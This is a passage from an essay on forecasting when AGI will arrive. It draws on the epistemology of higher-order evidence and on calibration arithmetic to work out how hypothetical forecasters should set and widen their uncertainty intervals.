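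In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) defends a "total evidence view", on which people should weigh the original evidence together with what they learn about each other's opinions. An example from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz shows the appeal of this view. Anton and Ana have the same evidence, but Anton interprets it correctly and Ana reaches the opposite conclusion. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the calibrationist rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. Sliwa and Horowitz propose that both should be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports it. But Ana can't follow this advice, since she doesn't know that she has misread the evidence.

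Maria Lasonen-Aarnio makes a more general objection. If Aisha's evidence supports having enough fuel, a rule of rationality requires her to believe she has enough. Perhaps that rule has an exception for hypoxia, but then she could get evidence that she is misapplying the exception, and any further exception would raise the same problem. A single rule covering every situation would be too complicated to grasp. It would also have to hold however much evidence Aisha had that she was unreliable, and if any rule can do that, the original rule might too. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel, while believing that her evidence may well not support that confidence.

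Horowitz replies that this would let people prove their reliability far too easily. Aisha could do many such calculations, stay confident in each answer and count every one as a success. She could then conclude from her perfect record that hypoxia never affected her. Forecasters would make much the same mistake if they graded old predictions by their current opinions instead of outcomes.

In later work, Lasonen-Aarnio allows that we can criticize Aisha for a bad habit, because people who ignore warnings about their own reasoning will often be wrong. This narrows the disagreement about anyone who forecasts regularly. Schoenfield similarly distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you have to leave home at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to make may be to leave at 10:00. Likewise, the best forecast is the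 one the evidence supports, but someone who habitually claims too much precision may do better by planning to widen her intervals.

Such a plan will sometimes make a good forecast worse. If a forecaster's width was already right, widening it by a factor of 1.5 lowers her expected log score by 0.13 nats. If it should have been 1.5 times as wide, not widening it lowers her expected score by 0.22 nats. So she should choose the full widening over none if she thinks there is more than about a 37% chance that she needs it.

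Owen publishes a wide forecast while thinking that a perfect reader of the same evidence would probably give a narrow one. Philosophers call this sort of mismatch *epistemic akrasia*, and it may still seem incoherent. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, finds that it is fairly common under the more promising of two models of higher-order evidence, and he suggests that this might not be a bad thing. It seems harmless in Owen's case, because he may be sure that the perfect reader's interval would be narrow without knowing whether it would be centred 6, 10 or 20 years away.

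### Four questions for a forecaster

The four tests below, which combine the philosophy with the calibration research, may help a forecaster tell Ruth's situation from Owen's. They are not an established method, and nobody seems to have checked how well they work.

| Question | Answer if the evidence is thin | Answer if the forecaster is unreliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would an able person with the same evidence be as unsure? | Yes | No |
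| What would narrow the forecast? | Findings about AI | A check of the forecaster's reasoning |
| How large were past errors on similar questions? | About as large as stated | Larger than stated |
| Does the answer change when asked again a week later? | Not much | Often a good deal |

**Would an able person be as unsure?** This test relies on Christensen's observation that higher-order evidence affects different people differently. The drug gives the volunteer, but not her sober friend, a reason to doubt their shared answer to the puzzle. Thin evidence gives everyone a reason to be unsure. Ruth could give her evidence to several good forecasters without telling them her own forecast, and see whether their intervals are about as wide as hers.

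If a forecaster's peers all say 7 to 14 years and her range is much wider, hers is probably too wide, but theirs might all be too narrow. A small difference is even weaker evidence of a mistake. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident in a hypothesis and the other slightly less so, and argues that both can be perfectly reasonable. Anyone who denies this has to hold that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence.

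The test also can't detect gaps in the evidence that everyone receives. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* gives the example of a doctor who has taken a drug that makes her miss important symptoms. She may reason excellently about the symptoms she notices, but a colleague who works from her notes will probably make the same wrong diagnosis. A forecaster who reads only newsletters by AI enthusiasts could mislead her reviewers in the same way, so she should also ask them what evidence is missing.

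**What would narrow the forecast?** Ruth might say she would drop many of her late dates if AI systems began to design useful new evaluations, which they failed to do in METR's test. Owen may have no such finding in mind, because he thinks the evidence already points to a date.

We can check whether Ruth's answer is consistent by using the variance formula for vague definitions, which also applies to findings. On the log scale, her total variance equals the average variance she expects to have left after the finding, plus the variance in where it will put her centre. Suppose her standard deviation is now 0.78, and she expects a finding to reduce it to 0.6. The finding must then be able to move her centre by about √(0.78² − 0.6²), or 0.5, which would take her median from 10 years to about 6 or 16. Her answer is inconsistent if she says that the finding would narrow her forecast but leave her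 median at 10 years whatever it showed.

A forecaster's uncertainty may come from ignorance even if she can't name a finding that would change her forecast. AGI might depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, and nobody knows what evidence of those would look like. She can also easily name findings that only sound relevant, so she should write down in advance how far each would move her forecast and see whether she keeps to it.

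**How large were past errors?** For each resolved question, the forecaster divides her error by the standard deviation she stated. She squares these ratios, averages the squares and takes the square root. A result near 1 means her widths were about right, while 1.5 means her errors were typically 1.5 times as large as she had claimed.

A short record can't measure this well. With 20 independent, normally distributed errors, a result of 1.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.2. With five errors, the interval is about 0.9 to 3.7, so she can't be sure she was overprecise. Questions that share a cause give even less information.

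A forecaster's record doesn't show why she was wrong. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, asks when it is fair to infer that people are irrationally overconfident because, say, only 60% of their "80%" opinions are true. One reason for caution is how the questions were chosen. If a magazine collects only the AI results that surprised everyone, even an excellent forecaster will do badly on them. If she then used those results to adjust her forecasts on ordinary questions, she would make them too wide.

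**Does the answer change a week later?** Suppose Owen estimates his median from scratch each week for four weeks and gets 7, 14, 9 and 13 years. On a log scale, these answers have a standard deviation of 0.32, more than the 0.26 implied by his interval of 7 to 14 years. If nothing happened in AI that month, the variation came from his own judgment.

He could widen his interval to allow for this, to about 6 to 17 years if the 0.26 covers all his other uncertainty. Or he could average the four answers, which halves the error from his own inconsistency if their errors are independent. That removes most of the need for extra width, so he can publish an interval of about 7 to 15 years.

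A stable answer proves less, because Owen might remember what he said last week or make the same mistake every time. Some AI researchers seem to have said AI was about the same number of years away whenever anyone asked, so they would have passed this test even as their forecasts became badly outdated.

### What to do about each problem

Ruth's forecast should include her ignorance from the start, both the uncertainty within each account of AI progress and the uncertainty about which account is right. She then has no reason to widen the forecast further out of modesty. If it still seems too narrow, she should look for an account she left out.

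If a forecaster's past errors were larger than her stated uncertainty implied, she can widen her distribution by the measured amount. She doesn't need to know whether she misread the evidence or underestimated how thin it was, as long as the new question resembles the old ones.

Owen's case is harder if he doubts himself but has no record. He should first ask whether he has a positive reason for the doubt. David Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish between lacking independent reasons to trust one's judgment and having independent reasons to think it mistaken. They argue that if people had to give up every belief for which they lacked independent reasons to trust their judgment, they would doubt almost everything. So "I could be wrong" isn't much of a reason for Owen to change his forecast. A better reason would be that his salary depends on AGI arriving soon, or that he reached his conclusion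 after 36 hours without sleep.

If Owen has such a reason, stretching his forecast may still be the wrong response. The volunteer who learns about the drug has to set aside the reasoning that led to her answer. Owen's reasoning put his median at 10 years, so if he stretches his forecast around that date, he still relies on that reasoning. He would do better to move toward a forecast that doesn't depend on it, such as a base rate or a pool of other people's forecasts.

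Suppose the pool has a median of 25 years and an 80% interval of 7 to 90 years, and Owen thinks there is a 50% chance that his own reading is sound.

| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | Chance of arrival within 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owen's own reading | 10 years | 7–14 years | 0.02% |
| The pool | 25 years | 7–90 years | 3.3% |
| Owen's reading, stretched | 10 years | 4–27 years | 12% |
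| Half his reading, half the pool | 12 years | 7–58 years | 1.7% |

The stretched forecast gives a 12% chance of arrival within four years, though neither his own reading nor the pool puts that chance above 3.3%. The 12% comes only from his assumption that his reading, if wrong, is as likely to be too late as too early. The combined forecast widens mostly at the late end, where the other forecasters put their probability. If they had expected AGI sooner than he did, it would have widened more at the early end.

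### Choosing a width

Ruth can use these rules to set her own width, again working on the log scale. She starts with a median of 10 years. Within a typical model of AI progress, her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.6. The models' central dates also differ from each other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Her total is

√(0.6² + 0.5²) = √0.61 = 0.78

Her 80% interval extends 1.28 × 0.78 = 1.0 on each side on a natural-log scale. Since e^1.0 is about 2.7, the interval runs from 10/2.7 to 10 × 2.7, or 3.7 to 27 years.

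Ruth then checks her record. Her past ranges also allowed for uncertainty between models, but her errors were 1.5 times as large as she had stated. She multiplies 0.78 by 1.5 to get 1.17, which widens her interval to 2.2 to 45 years.

| Arrival | Before the stretch | After the stretch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 1 year | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Within 2 years | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| Within 5 years | 19% | 28% |
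| Within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| After more than 30 years | 8% | 17% |
| After more than 50 years | 2.0% | 8.5% |

Widening the forecast more than quadrupled Ruth's probability that AGI arrives within two years, though people often treat a wider timeline as a more cautious claim about how soon it could come. A ministry that prepares for any risk above 5% would have ignored her first forecast but would now have to act. Widening a forecast raises the probability of early dates as well as late ones, and she needs to be able to defend both increases.

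If she doesn't believe the 8.5%, she should check the direction of her past errors. If events mostly came later than she expected, she should either move her centre later or stretch only the late side of her interval, which would give 3.7 to 45 years and leave the two-year chance at 2%. But results on AI benchmarks have more often come early than late, so the extra probability on early dates is harder to dismiss.

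Ruth may also doubt that a record from one-year questions applies to a forecast of 10 years or more. If she sees a 50% chance that it does, she should average the variances, as with any doubt about the right width. Her multiplier is then √((1 + 1.5²)/2), or 1.27. The interval becomes 2.8 to 36 years, with a 5.3% chance of arrival within two years.

### Counting the same error twice

The calculation would have been wrong if Ruth's past ranges had come from a single model and allowed only for the uncertainty within it. Her past errors would then have included those caused by the model itself being wrong, so a ratio of 1.5 would mean that her total error was typically 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Adding the uncertainty between models before multiplying by 1.5 would count the risk of using the wrong model twice.

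The right calculation depends on what her record covers. If all the models roughly agreed on her past questions, such as those about next year's benchmark scores, she can learn little from her errors about the risk of choosing the wrong model for AGI. In that case, she should stretch the 0.6 first and then add the 0.5.

| What the record covers | Calculation | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance within 2 years |
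| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges from one model, on questions where that model could be as wrong as it could be about AGI | 1.5 × 0.6 | 0.90 | 3.2–32 years | 3.7% |
| Ranges from one model, on questions where the models agreed | √(0.9² + 0.5²) | 1.03 | 2.7–37 years | 5.9% |
| Ranges that already allowed for differences between models | 1.5 × 0.78 | 1.17 | 2.2–45 years | 8.5% |

Ruth could also count her errors twice by applying the correction again. Having stretched her interval to 2.2 to 45 years, she might remember that her intervals are usually too narrow and multiply by 1.5 once more, which would give about 1 to 95 years. Roush's *Second Guessing* offers a principled way to know when to stop doubting oneself. Ruth has reason to stop after the first correction because her record describes only her uncorrected ranges. It provides no evidence that the corrected ones are too narrow,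 and she would need a new record of corrected forecasts to find out.
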